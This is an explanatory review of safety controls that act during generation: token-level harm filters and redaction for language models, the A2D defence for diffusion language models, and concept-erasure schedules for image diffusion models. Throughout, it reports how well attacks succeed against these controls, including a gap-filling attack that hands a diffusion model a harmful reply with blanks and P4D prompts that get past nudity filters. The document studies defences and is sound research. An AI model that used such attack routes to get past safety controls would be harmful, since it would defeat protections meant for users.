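Suppose a user asks a toy model how to stop a smoke alarm from beeping. The model always answers in three tokens, and the only unsafe answers are those that tell the user to remove the alarm.

| Text so far | Candidate token | Probability | Value after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Just | 60% | 0.28 |
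| (nothing) | Try | 40% | 0.90 |
| Just | remove | 90% | 0.20 |
| Just | replace | 10% | 1 |
| Just remove | it | 80% | 0 |
| Just remove | dust | 20% | 1 |
| Just replace | batteries | 100% | 1 |
| Try | removing | 20% | 0.50 |
| Try | replacing | 80% | 1 |
| Try removing | it | 50% | 0 |
| Try removing | dust | 50% | 1 |
| Try replacing | batteries | 100% | 1 |

We calculate the values backwards from the end. "Just remove" has a value of 0.2, because it is safe only if "dust" follows. "Just" therefore has a value of $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times1=0.28$. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks "Just", a harmless word, because it usually leads to bad advice. With a threshold of 0.25, it allows "Just" but blocks "remove". With a threshold of 0.1, it allows both and blocks only "it". All three settings make every answer safe, but a higher threshold acts earlier and closer to the plan. Because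 the filter scores each token by where the text is likely to go, it also forecasts the plan.

A filter that acts earlier changes more safe answers. Without the filter, 52.8% of the toy model's answers are safe, and 32% of those begin with "Just". A threshold of 0.3 changes all the safe answers that begin with "Just", while a threshold of 0.1 changes no safe answers.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. If a share $p$ of the model's replies to a prompt is safe, the share of those safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

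$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the smoke alarm example, with $c=0.3$, this bound is 38%, compared with the actual 32%. If 99% of replies are safe, even a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 1% of the safe ones. The proof uses the odds of harm, $(1-V)/V$. Among replies that turn out safe, the next token leaves these odds unchanged on average, so Ville's inequality limits how often they ever become large.

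Nobody can calculate the exact value for a real model, so the researchers estimate it with a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The proof does not cover these estimates, so the researchers choose the threshold on separate safe replies to ensure that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of them. During generation, the software draws one token. If it fails, the software draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does.

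On prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, 84% of replies were harmless without the filter. With it, the results were:

| Limit $\alpha$ on disturbed safe replies | Harmless replies | Replies judged helpful | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
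| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The strictest limit on disturbance gave no measurable safety benefit. Large improvements came only when the filter could alter a substantial share of safe replies. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. It is not much larger than the sampling error, and some of it may be intended, because the judge counted refusals of harmful requests as unhelpful.

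One of the researchers' examples resembles the smoke alarm case. A user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, and both replies began by offering to "provide some". The unfiltered reply continued with "advice" and discussed planning a theft, while the filtered reply continued with "tips" and turned to jewellery appraisal. The two words mean nearly the same thing, but they led to different plans. In another example, the filter turned a safe reply about drug equipment into an unsafe one.

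### Blacking out the harmful words

Some replies mix useful and harmful information, so stopping them or changing their plan loses the useful part. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that hides only the harmful words. An activator reads the language model's activations and estimates whether the conversation as a whole is harmful. If its score passes a threshold, a router scores individual tokens. The system shows a redaction mark in place of each token that passes the router's own threshold.

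The language model still receives the original token as context for the next one. This keeps the text coherent, since the model never has to continue from a gap. But a harmful plan also continues unchanged behind the redactions, so the control has to catch each harmful detail separately. The router is designed to use the words on both sides of a token. In a live reply, the later words don't exist yet, so the router would have to hold text back until they do.

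The activator was at least 99.97% accurate on the three models tested. The router was less reliable. On Llama-3-8B, under the stricter of two scoring rules, it redacted 86.7% of harmful tokens, and 85.4% of the tokens it redacted were harmful.

Even so, attack success rates on that model fell from 11.6–40.0%, depending on the attack, to 0.9–6.8%. Removing most of the important words is probably enough to make many harmful answers useless. On Mistral-7B, plain harmful requests still succeeded 15.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. General abilities hardly changed, and the largest loss on MMLU-Pro was 1.4 points. But a knowledge test is weak evidence about how often the control needlessly redacts harmless replies that look risky.

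### When the model fills in words in any order

These methods assume that models write text from left to right. In a masked diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in any order, harmful words can appear anywhere. An attacker can also give the model a harmful reply with gaps to fill in.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *A2D* that safety training had changed the predictions of two such models, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, mostly in the first few denoising steps, compared with the base model. This was true whether the models filled the blanks from left to right, in random order or starting with the words they were most certain of. The protection was therefore concentrated in the words chosen first, wherever they appeared in the text.

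The A2D defence blanks out a random share of the tokens in a harmful reply and trains the model to put an end-of-text token in every blank. With safe replies, the model learns to restore the original words. The model then doesn't have to refuse with a sentence at the start, because it can end the text from any blank at any step. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence that, unlike A2D, doesn't change the model's weights.

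| Model | Success of the gap-filling attack, before / after A2D | Average success of five attacks, before / after | Maths score, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 82.9% / 1.3% | 60.2% / 6.8% | 41.4 / 40.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 82.7% / 3.5% | 58.4% / 9.1% | 46.9 / 44.8 |
| Dream | 84.4% / 0.0% | 40.2% / 2.8% | 57.2 / 55.9 |

The protection held for all five filling orders that Jeung and colleagues tried, but it was weaker for some. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt still succeeded against LLaDA 22.5% of the time when the model filled blanks from left to right, compared with 8.8% from right to left.

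In a harsher test, the attacker supplied an entire harmful reply except for one sentence. This settled the plan and left the model only a detail to write, so a control on the opening could not have helped. A2D reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero on all three models.

A2D caused no refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts. On 70 long prompts that look harmful but are safe, the share LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1% with A2D, while the share LLaDA-1.5 answered rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

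After this training, if the prompt is plainly harmful, the model also assigns a high probability to the end-of-text token at the first blank, before it has filled in anything. Stopping whenever this probability passed 0.9 made LLaDA-1.5's refusals six times as fast and led it to refuse 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. If harmful content appears later, the probability rises during generation and the model can end the reply there.

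## Should unwanted image content be removed while the layout forms or while texture is refined?

An image diffusion model changes the whole picture at every denoising step, gradually turning a rough layout into fine texture, so it has no opening words to control. To stop a model from depicting something, such as nudity or a trademarked character, developers use concept erasure, which changes the model or its sampling. Some researchers erase the concept in the first few steps, and others only in the steps after that. Both groups report good results.

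### What each stage settles

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) changed the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at different stages of image generation to see what they could still control at each stage. To decide what to change, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, here 5,120. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as dogs or a cartoon look.

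The layout starts to form almost immediately. In the first of 50 steps, the output showed no trace of the final picture, but the model's features already indicated roughly where each object would be. The predicted and actual regions overlapped on about 26% of their combined area. By the middle of the process, the predictions had nearly stopped improving.

The researchers then intervened. For layout, they tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the picture, by strengthening the object's features there and suppressing them everywhere else. For style, they strengthened a feature such as "cartoon" across the whole picture. The last column of the table shows how much the style interventions changed the image, on a scale where 0 means no visible change:

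| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Image closer to the chosen style | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40%) | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle (next 40%) | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final (last 20%) | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

An object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance, so the final interventions had no effect on layout. The style column counts any increase in similarity to the style as a success, which is a lenient standard. The average increase in the final stage was less than a third of the increase in the middle stage, and the pictures showed only minor changes in texture. Early style interventions mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the style.

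The layout comparison is slightly uneven because Tinaz and colleagues intervened ten times as strongly in the early stage as in the middle one. But the middle-stage interventions already distorted the pictures, so making them stronger probably would not have moved the objects. In one middle-stage attempt to move a book, a teacup in the target area turned into a second book. The model had fixed where objects would be, but not entirely what they would be. This matters for safety because the identity of an object, rather than its position, often makes a picture harmful.

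### The decisive steps depend on the concept

In *SPARE*, Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test, switching from one prompt to another partway through generating an image. If the final image still matches the first prompt, whatever differs between the two prompts was already fixed in the image before the switch.

When they switched from "green apple" to "red apple" after 5 of 30 steps, the apple stayed green. When they switched from a fox to a dog halfway through, the model still produced a dog. This is surprising because colour sounds like a detail and species like part of the plan. The apple result also differs from Li and Chen's pictures of cars, in which colour seemed to come last. A likely reason is that an apple can fill much of the picture with one colour, which makes the colour a low-frequency feature, while a fox and a dog have similar outlines and differ mostly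 in finer features. These are single examples, but they suggest that a concept's meaning is a poor guide to when the model determines it.

SPARE erases a concept by training the model to treat a prompt for it as a prompt for something else. It adds noise to a training picture, up to a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c_o,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t)\|^2\big]$$

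Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $c_f$ is the prompt to forget and $c_o$ is its replacement. $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's estimate of the noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimate from the model being trained. Such training normally draws the step $t$ at random from the whole range. Mola and colleagues also tried drawing it only from the early part of generation (400 to 1,000), only from the late part (1 to 600), or from a custom range. They used prompt switching to set the custom range, which covers the steps where the switch still makes a difference.

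The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased style after 50 training steps, so lower is better:

| Erased style → replacement | Early | Late | Whole range | Custom range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist Sketch → Bricks | 50% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Bricks → Byzantine | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Cartoon → Cold Warm | 66% | 100% | 88% | 72% |
| Color Fantasy → Comic Etch | 76% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
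| Comic Etch → Crayon | 72% | 60% | 34% | 46% |
| Cubism → Dadaism | 56% | 42% | 44% | 20% |
| Picasso → Cartoon | 52% | 0% | 22% | 4% |

Late training beat early training on five of the seven styles but did much worse on the other two. The custom range had the lowest average, at 31%, compared with 37% for the whole range. The test was small and used very little training, and the comparison did not include damage to other styles.

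The right steps also depend on the replacement. Prompt switching selected noise levels from 300 to 900 for replacing Angelina Jolie with Vin Diesel, but 100 to 600 for replacing her with Jennifer Lopez. Mola and colleagues explain that Jolie and Lopez share more of their basic structure, so the model separates them later. The selected range beat the whole range in every celebrity comparison, though by small margins. The method's main drawback is that a person or a classifier has to judge which concept each switched picture shows, and classifiers aren't always reliable.

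### Removing content in the first steps

*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence for acting early. Its control changes how the prompt influences the picture without changing the model's weights. In text-to-image models, this influence comes through attention, in which each part of the picture takes a weighted average of vectors, called "values", computed from the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the values of a cat prompt and a dog prompt in the image model FLUX, the animal in the picture changed.

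To erase a concept, the software computes a value vector $\hat v$ for it and removes the part of each prompt vector $v$ that points in the same direction:

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{\hat v\cdot v}{\hat v\cdot\hat v}\,\hat v$$

If $v=(3,4)$, $\hat v=(1,0)$ and $\delta=1$, the result is $(0,4)$. The multiplier $\delta$ grows with the similarity between the two vectors, so words unrelated to the concept change little.

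The timing test tried to remove the cartoon dog Snoopy from images that FLUX generated in 30 denoising steps. Applying the control during steps 1 to 6 kept Snoopy out of the picture, whether or not the control continued afterwards. When the control started after step 6, it could not reliably remove the character. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply it only during the first six steps. They show the effect in example pictures but do not report success rates for the different windows.

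The control did little damage to pictures of other things. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. With Snoopy erased, FID for pictures of dogs was 9.25, compared with at least 23.86 for seven other methods. Nudity was harder to remove. Across a standard set of risky prompts, detections of nudity on FLUX fell from 460 to 146. The timing test covered only Snoopy, so the first six steps may not be the best choice for nudity.

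Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, steer FLUX throughout generation. They collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and average the differences between the resulting activations. This gives a direction $v$. During generation, the software replaces each chosen activation $X$ with

$$\tilde X=X-\alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero when the prompt is barely related to the concept, or when a classifier finds little sign of the concept in the activations. On a four-step version of FLUX, nudity detections fell from 612 to 105, and the quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. Stronger steering removed more nudity but made ordinary pictures worse.

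A direction computed at the first step worked about as well at later steps as separate directions computed for each one, so the model seems to represent a concept in much the same way throughout generation. If that also holds for the value vectors in Uni-AdaVD, its failure after step 6 is more likely to be because Snoopy was already established in the image than because the direction was outdated. But SHIFT steers at every step, so its overall results can't show which steps produced the effect. A four-step model also leaves little choice of stage, since its first step is a quarter of the process, while Uni-AdaVD's six steps out of 30 are a fifth.

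Zhou and colleagues describe a related control, Differential Vector Erasure. It acts on the velocity, the direction in which models such as FLUX move the whole picture at each step. It takes the difference between the unwanted concept and a harmless one, and removes the part of the velocity that points along that difference.

### Removing content after the layout forms

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, argue for leaving the early steps alone. Their method, ANT, is based on classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make a picture follow its prompt. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The sampler then exaggerates the difference. ANT keeps this guidance at first and later reverses it:

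$$\epsilon^{\text{cfg}}_\theta(z_t,t,c)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(t-t')\cdot\delta(c)$$

$$\delta(c)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $c$ is the prompt and $s$ is the strength of the guidance. The step $t$ counts down from 50 to 1. The sign function is $+1$ while $t$ is above the switching point $t'$ and $-1$ from then on. Suppose the estimate for one number in the picture is 2 without the prompt and 3 with it, and $s=5$. Before the switch, the sampler uses $2+5=7$, which moves the picture towards the prompt. After the switch, it uses $2-5=-3$, which moves the picture away.

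Li, Lu and colleagues reversed the guidance after 5, 15 or 25 of the 50 steps. After 5 steps, the picture lost its structure. Early guidance normally leads from noise to something that looks like a natural image, and reversing it before then pushes the picture away from the prompt without leading it to any other plausible image. Reversing after 15 steps turned a doctor into a model and a man into a woman, and the results still looked like natural pictures of people. After 25 steps, only fine details changed, because the critical window for setting the concept had passed.

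The finished method trains this behaviour into the model. One part of the training keeps the early predictions pointing towards the prompt, and another makes the later ones point away from it. Two further parts preserve the model's predictions without a prompt, because changes to those affect every concept. Li, Lu and colleagues tested the parts by erasing 100 celebrities and checking how often a face classifier recognised them and 100 others:

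| Training | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Erase at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Erase at later steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Erase at later steps and preserve early guidance | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Full method | 4.3% | 88.1% |

Limiting the erasure to later steps preserved slightly more of the other celebrities and erased slightly less. Explicitly preserving the early guidance had larger effects, increasing preservation and reducing erasure. Compared with erasure at all steps, the full method preserved about ten points more of the other celebrities but erased 2.4 points less.

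ANT also reduced nudity. Over 4,703 risky prompts, it cut the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 743 to 23. Timing can explain only part of this result, because the detector still found 295 when the same method trained the whole denoising network instead of a selected subset of its weights.

Later steps also matter in Kusumba, Patel and colleagues' *EraseFlow* (2025). This method generates a picture from a safe prompt, such as "fully dressed", and records every step. It then trains the model to follow the same path when the prompt asks for nudity, by minimising

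$$\Big(\log\frac{Z}{\beta}+\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}\Big)^2$$

Inside the sum, the numerator measures how likely the model is to take a recorded step when given the unwanted prompt $c$. The denominator measures how likely the reverse step is, which adds noise back to the image. $Z$ is a learned number and $\beta$ is a constant. The sum runs over the whole path, so every step could contribute to training.

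To save memory, Kusumba and colleagues trained on only 20 of the 50 steps. The erasure was most robust when they used 10 random steps from the first 40 and all of the last 10. It was less robust when they used only early steps or chose steps uniformly at random. A uniformly random choice also includes some late steps, so the model apparently needs a lot of training on them. With the best choice, an attack that searches for prompts to bring nudity back succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the next best method that did not train on such attacks.

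### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about labels. In training, ANT sets $t'$ to 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for art styles. If these numbers use the same countdown from 50, the reversal starts after only 7, 10 and 3 steps. The stage that Li, Lu and colleagues call "mid-to-late" would then cover at least 80% of the process. Uni-AdaVD acts in the first 20%, so the two methods would overlap for nudity and art styles. The overlap is approximate because the models remove noise at different rates, so the same fraction of steps can leave different amounts of noise.

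In ANT's own demonstration, reversing the guidance after 5 steps broke the structure, but the trained version for art styles reverses it after 3. Training may steer the image less strongly than reversing the guidance directly does, or style may need less protection than the shape of a person.

The methods also differ in how they treat the rest of the prompt. Reversed guidance pushes the picture away from everything in the prompt, so with "a doctor in a hospital" it moves away from the hospital as well as the doctor. Uni-AdaVD removes one concept and lets the remaining words guide the picture as usual. The broken structures are therefore evidence against reversing guidance early, but not against every early control. Tinaz and colleagues' early interventions moved objects while leaving other things in the scene, such as a flower, in place.

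Whether a method steers the sampling or trains the model also matters. Steering can act at step 3 and leave step 30 unchanged, but training changes weights that the model uses at every step, so training on late steps alone can alter the early ones. Li, Lu and colleagues found this when they limited erasure to later steps, and it is why ANT explicitly protects the early predictions. EraseFlow's result concerns which steps to train on, so it doesn't contradict Uni-AdaVD's, which concerns when to steer.

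The choice of concept probably explains another part of the disagreement. Snoopy has a distinctive outline and large areas of plain white, which the model is likely to settle early. EraseFlow replaces nudity with clothing, and a clothed figure can have the same pose and position as an unclothed one, so the model could settle that difference later, by analogy with the fox and the dog. Uni-AdaVD's test on one character is too narrow to confirm this explanation, but it fits SPARE's finding that the decisive steps depend on both the concept and its replacement.

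Finally, the studies emphasise different kinds of damage. ANT aims to keep the scene coherent when a user asks for the erased concept. Zhou and colleagues mainly measured whether pictures of other things stayed the same. An early control can do well on their measure and still ruin the picture for someone who asks for an erased concept such as Snoopy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Lu and colleagues also measured the effect on pictures of unrelated celebrities and ordinary scenes. EraseFlow's timing test measured resistance to attack, which Li, Lu and colleagues left for future work.

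A fair comparison would apply the same control to the same model in different windows, on several concepts. SPARE's style experiment comes closest, and neither stage gave better results every time. For a character with a distinctive shape, the evidence favours acting in the first steps. For content that shares its layout with a harmless alternative, a developer has good reason to keep applying the control in later steps. Developers can use prompt switching to find out which case applies before choosing a window, and it takes little compute.

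### Image models that work scale by scale

Some image models replace denoising steps with a series of versions of the picture. The first is very small and coarse, and each later version is larger, more detailed and based on the ones before. This coarse-to-fine order is part of the design, so a developer knows where the rough layout comes from without measuring it.

Controls that change noise estimates or guidance during denoising don't carry over directly to these models. But the prompt still enters through attention, so Uni-AdaVD can remove a concept from the value vectors as before. On one such model, Switti-AR, it reduced nudity detections from 86 to 31, while four other methods left between 48 and 60. It also changed ordinary pictures less than those methods did. The timing test on FLUX doesn't show which scales matter most in these models, so even though the order of scales is fixed,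 a developer would still have to test whether nudity is determined at the smaller scales or the larger ones.

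## How should a limited amount of suppression be spread over the steps of image generation?

ANT starts erasing only after the first few steps and Uni-AdaVD stops after the sixth, but a control can also act at every step and vary its strength. Suppressing a concept also disturbs other parts of the picture, so Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, look for the schedule of strengths that removes a given amount of the concept with the least damage.

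Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification (TASN) builds on an earlier method called spectral nullification. In Stable Diffusion, attention layers use matrices to turn the prompt into changes to the picture. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix into components, each of which responds to one direction in the prompt and produces one direction of change in the picture. Spectral nullification finds the 20% of components that respond most to the unwanted concept and switches them off at every denoising step. TASN starts from the same 20% but varies which ones it suppresses and how strongly.

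### Concept energy

Concept energy measures how strongly the prompt adds a concept to the picture at a given step. Bandara and colleagues run the model on pairs of prompts, such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman", and record what the attention layers add in each case. The difference between the two is the contribution of the word "nude". They measure the size of that difference along each component $i$, average it over six prompt pairs to get $\bar\delta_i(t)$, and combine the components:

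$$E(t)=\sqrt{\sum_i \bar\delta_i(t)^2}$$

If only two components differ, by 3 and 4, the energy is 5.

They did this for 36 concepts over 30 denoising steps. Twelve were sensitive content such as nudity, gore and weapons, twelve were objects such as churches and guitars, and twelve were styles such as Picasso and watercolour. The table gives the average step by which half and 90% of the total energy had gone into the picture:

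| Concepts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, half / 90% | SDXL, half / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.2 / 13.6 | 5.2 / 14.9 |
| Objects | 6.3 / 18.1 | 7.2 / 19.6 |
| Styles | 8.7 / 22.4 | 9.9 / 23.2 |

In both models, sensitive content fades first, then objects, then styles. This order holds on average, so a particular object can still fade earlier than a particular kind of harmful content.

The result for content weakens the earlier suggestion that a model determines whether a figure is nude late in generation because clothed and unclothed figures can share a pose. EraseFlow did need a lot of training on late steps to erase nudity robustly, but both findings can be true, because energy measures the prompt's influence, and a model can keep developing nudity already in the picture after that influence has faded.

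The fading could also be a general property of attention, unrelated to the concept. To check this, Bandara and colleagues measured how well individual words matched the active components. "Nudity" matched strongly at first and then less and less, while unrelated words such as "algorithm" stayed near zero. This shows that the components respond to the concept, but it is weak evidence about timing because each word's score includes the components' energy as a factor. Any strong match would therefore fade along with the energy.

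### The least damaging schedule

Let $s_t$ be the strength of suppression at step $t$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let $e_t$ be the strength of the concept's signal at that step and $\eta_t$ the strength of the other signals that the same components carry. Bandara and colleagues assume that suppression removes $s_te_t$ of the concept and does $s_t^2\eta_t^2$ of damage, so doubling the suppression quadruples the damage. To remove at least $R$ in total, one solves

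$$\min_{s}\ \sum_t s_t^2\eta_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t s_te_t\ge R.$$

They also assume that the other signals are equally strong at every step, so $\eta_t=\eta$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the removal target, setting the derivative with respect to $s_t$ to zero gives

$$2s_t\eta^2-\lambda e_t=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_t=\frac{\lambda}{2\eta^2}\,e_t.$$

The best suppression is therefore proportional to the concept's signal. Choosing $\lambda$ to meet the target exactly gives $s_t=Re_t/\sum_u e_u^2$.

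Suppose there are two steps with energies 4 and 1, the target is 3 and $\eta=1$:

| Schedule | Suppression at step 1 | Suppression at step 2 | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Uniform | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| First step only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 |

All three schedules remove 3 units of the concept. Concentrating suppression on the first step accounts for most of the reduction in damage compared with the uniform schedule. Adding a little suppression at the second step reduces the damage slightly more, because damage grows with the square of the strength, so the first few per cent at any step do almost no damage.

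The derivation leaves out the upper limit on $s_t$. With a target of 4.5, the formula gives 106% suppression at the first step, which is impossible. With a target of 5, the only solution is complete suppression at both steps. The proportional schedule therefore helps only when a developer can accept incomplete removal.

TASN uses the measured energy $E(t)$ as its estimate of $e_t$. It sets $s_t=E(t)/\max_u E(u)$, so suppression is complete at the step with the most energy and weaker at the others. At each step, it does not suppress components that contribute less than a tenth as much as the strongest one.

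### Testing the timing

Bandara and colleagues first restricted ordinary spectral nullification to one part of the process at a time. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with P4D, a set of adversarial prompts that get past nudity controls. To measure collateral damage, they computed the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, on 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Steps with suppression | Attack success | CLIP score | Share of concept energy |
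|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | 31.54 | – |
| 0–5 | 37.85% | 31.47 | 43% |
| 5–10 | 57.64% | 31.41 | 23% |
| 10–20 | 63.18% | 31.24 | 22% |
| 20–30 | 67.43% | 31.12 | 12% |
| All | 18.54% | 30.64 | 100% |

Suppression in the first five steps did far more to stop attacks than suppression in the last ten, and lowered the CLIP score only a sixth as much. But over a third of the attacks still succeeded, so suppression in only the first five steps isn't enough against adversarial prompts.

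With its full schedule, TASN reduced attack success to 10.93% and kept the CLIP score at 31.37. Its total suppression, measured by adding up the components suppressed at each step, weighted by strength, was 39% of that used by uniform nullification. To test whether any lighter control would do as well, Bandara and colleagues cut uniform nullification to nearly the same total as TASN's. Attack success was then 43.27%, with a CLIP score of 31.16.

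This comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the lighter version reached the lower total by suppressing only the top 8% of components. Some components that carry the concept may have stayed on throughout. A cleaner test would keep all 20% and suppress them at a constant partial strength, or apply TASN's strengths in reverse order. In the closest available evidence, varying the strength over time with the full 20% gave 12.76% attack success and a CLIP score of 31.25, both better than complete suppression at every step.

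The advantage over uniform nullification also held for concepts other than nudity. Averaged over twelve concepts per category, the share of pictures in which a classifier still found the concept fell from 38.5% to 25.6% for content, from 45.2% to 36.7% for objects and from 54.8% to 41.2% for styles.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The theorem adds up the effects of the steps, and the window test supports this. The reductions in attack success from the four windows sum to 52.9 percentage points, compared with 51.2 for suppression at all steps. The losses in CLIP score sum to 0.92, compared with 0.90.

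The assumption that removal is proportional to energy fits less well, because a unit of energy reduced attack success more in the early steps. The first five steps had 43% of the energy but produced 60% of the summed reduction in attack success, while the last ten had 12% of the energy and produced 4% of the reduction.

The assumption that suppression does equal damage at every step holds inside the model, but apparently not in the finished image. Across steps, the strength of the other signals varied by only 9.4%, compared with 67.1% for concept energy. But the loss in CLIP score per suppressed step rose from 0.014 in the first window to 0.026, 0.030 and finally 0.042 in the later ones. This may be because the model has enough steps left to repair a disturbance only when it comes early.

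Both departures suggest concentrating suppression even more on the early steps. If the damage varies, the best strength is proportional to $e_t/\eta_t^2$. In the two-step example, doubling the damage at the second step halves the best suppression there, from 0.18 to 0.09. But keeping the original proportional schedule would raise the damage only from 0.545 to 0.561. The exact shape of the schedule also mattered little in the experiments. When Bandara and colleagues squared the relative energies to concentrate suppression further, attack success was 11.14% and the CLIP score was 31.42, both almost the same as before.

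The CLIP score may also understate the damage from early interventions. Tinaz and colleagues found that these can rearrange a whole scene, and a rearranged street still matches the caption "a city street" even if the user wanted the original composition. The rise in damage per step may therefore hold only for caption matching.

The theorem gives a reason to expect less collateral damage from TASN, but it can't explain why TASN also removed more nudity than uniform nullification while suppressing less. Under the theorem, no schedule can remove more of a concept than complete suppression at every step. One possible explanation is that some of the 20% carry signals for clothing at certain steps, so switching them off makes nudity more likely.

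### Waiting until the picture turns

TASN's schedule is the same for every picture, including harmless ones. A triggered control waits until the picture starts heading towards the unwanted concept. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, do this with an alignment score. Besides the usual noise estimates with and without the user's prompt, the model makes one at each step with words for the unwanted concept. Subtracting the estimate without a prompt from the other two gives the direction $d_c$ in which the prompt moves the picture and the direction $d_h$ in which the concept would move it. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

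$$\mathrm{score}(t)=\frac{d_c\cdot d_h}{\|d_c\|\,\|d_h\|}$$

If $d_c=(3,4)$ and $d_h=(4,3)$, the score is 0.96, above the threshold of 0.6 that Kil and colleagues use for nudity. If $d_h=(4,-3)$, the score is 0. Once the score passes the threshold, guidance starts and continues for the remaining steps. It acts mainly on the parts of the picture that show the concept and steers them towards a safe alternative, such as a clothed body.

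According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), an earlier method, Safe Latent Diffusion, already acted only when the prompt and the unwanted concept pointed in the same direction, and could stay active briefly afterwards.

Kil and colleagues tested the trigger by removing it, so that guidance ran at every step. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and seven kinds of harmful content. A vision-language model judged each picture, and the safety rate is the share of pictures that stayed on topic without a full violation:

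| Guidance | Safety rate | Full violations | CLIP score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 63.1% | 0.265 |
| At every step | 63.8% | 18.3% | 0.240 |
| After the trigger | 73.6% | 12.1% | 0.255 |

As with TASN, suppressing less often produced better pictures and less harm, though the effect on safety varied by concept. Removing the trigger raised full violations for shocking content from 3.3% to 35.0%, but the safety rate for sexual content was 98.3% either way.

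Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, adjust the strength of suppression as well as its timing. At each step, they estimate how much of the concept will be present in the finished picture, using the model's own noise predictions. If the estimate $P$ is below a limit $\tau$, they change nothing. Otherwise, they make the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings the estimate down to the limit. That change is $-\omega\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the concept and

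$$\omega=\frac{P-\tau}{k\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

The constant $k$ sets how much weight the estimate gives to the model's current forecast of the picture. If $P=5$, $\tau=2$, $k=1$ and $\|\Delta\|^2=6$, then $\omega=0.5$, and the estimate falls by $0.5\times6=3$, from 5 to the limit of 2. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply $\omega$ by a constant above 1 to make removal more reliable.

This resembles the proportional schedule, since both look for the least change that meets a removal target. The difference is that TASN takes its target and timing from averages over prompt pairs, while Choi and colleagues measure the picture in progress. They compared their method with suppression at a constant strength on P4D:

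| Model | Attack success: none / constant / adjusted | CLIP score: none / constant / adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.4% / 33.8% / 2.6% | 31.10 / 30.49 / 30.85 |
| SDXL | 74.8% / 20.5% / 6.0% | 32.13 / 31.71 / 32.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.5% / 13.9% / 6.0% | 31.90 / 31.72 / 31.78 |

Safety also improved in the newer models. Ordinary pictures still got slightly worse, so measuring the concept in each picture reduces this side effect but does not eliminate it.

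None of these experiments compares a triggered control with a fixed proportional schedule. Figures from different papers can't be used to make that comparison, because they can differ widely even when the test conditions are similar. Bandara and colleagues report that the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion let 11.71% of P4D attacks through, while Choi and colleagues report 91.4%, although both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same nudity detector with the same threshold.

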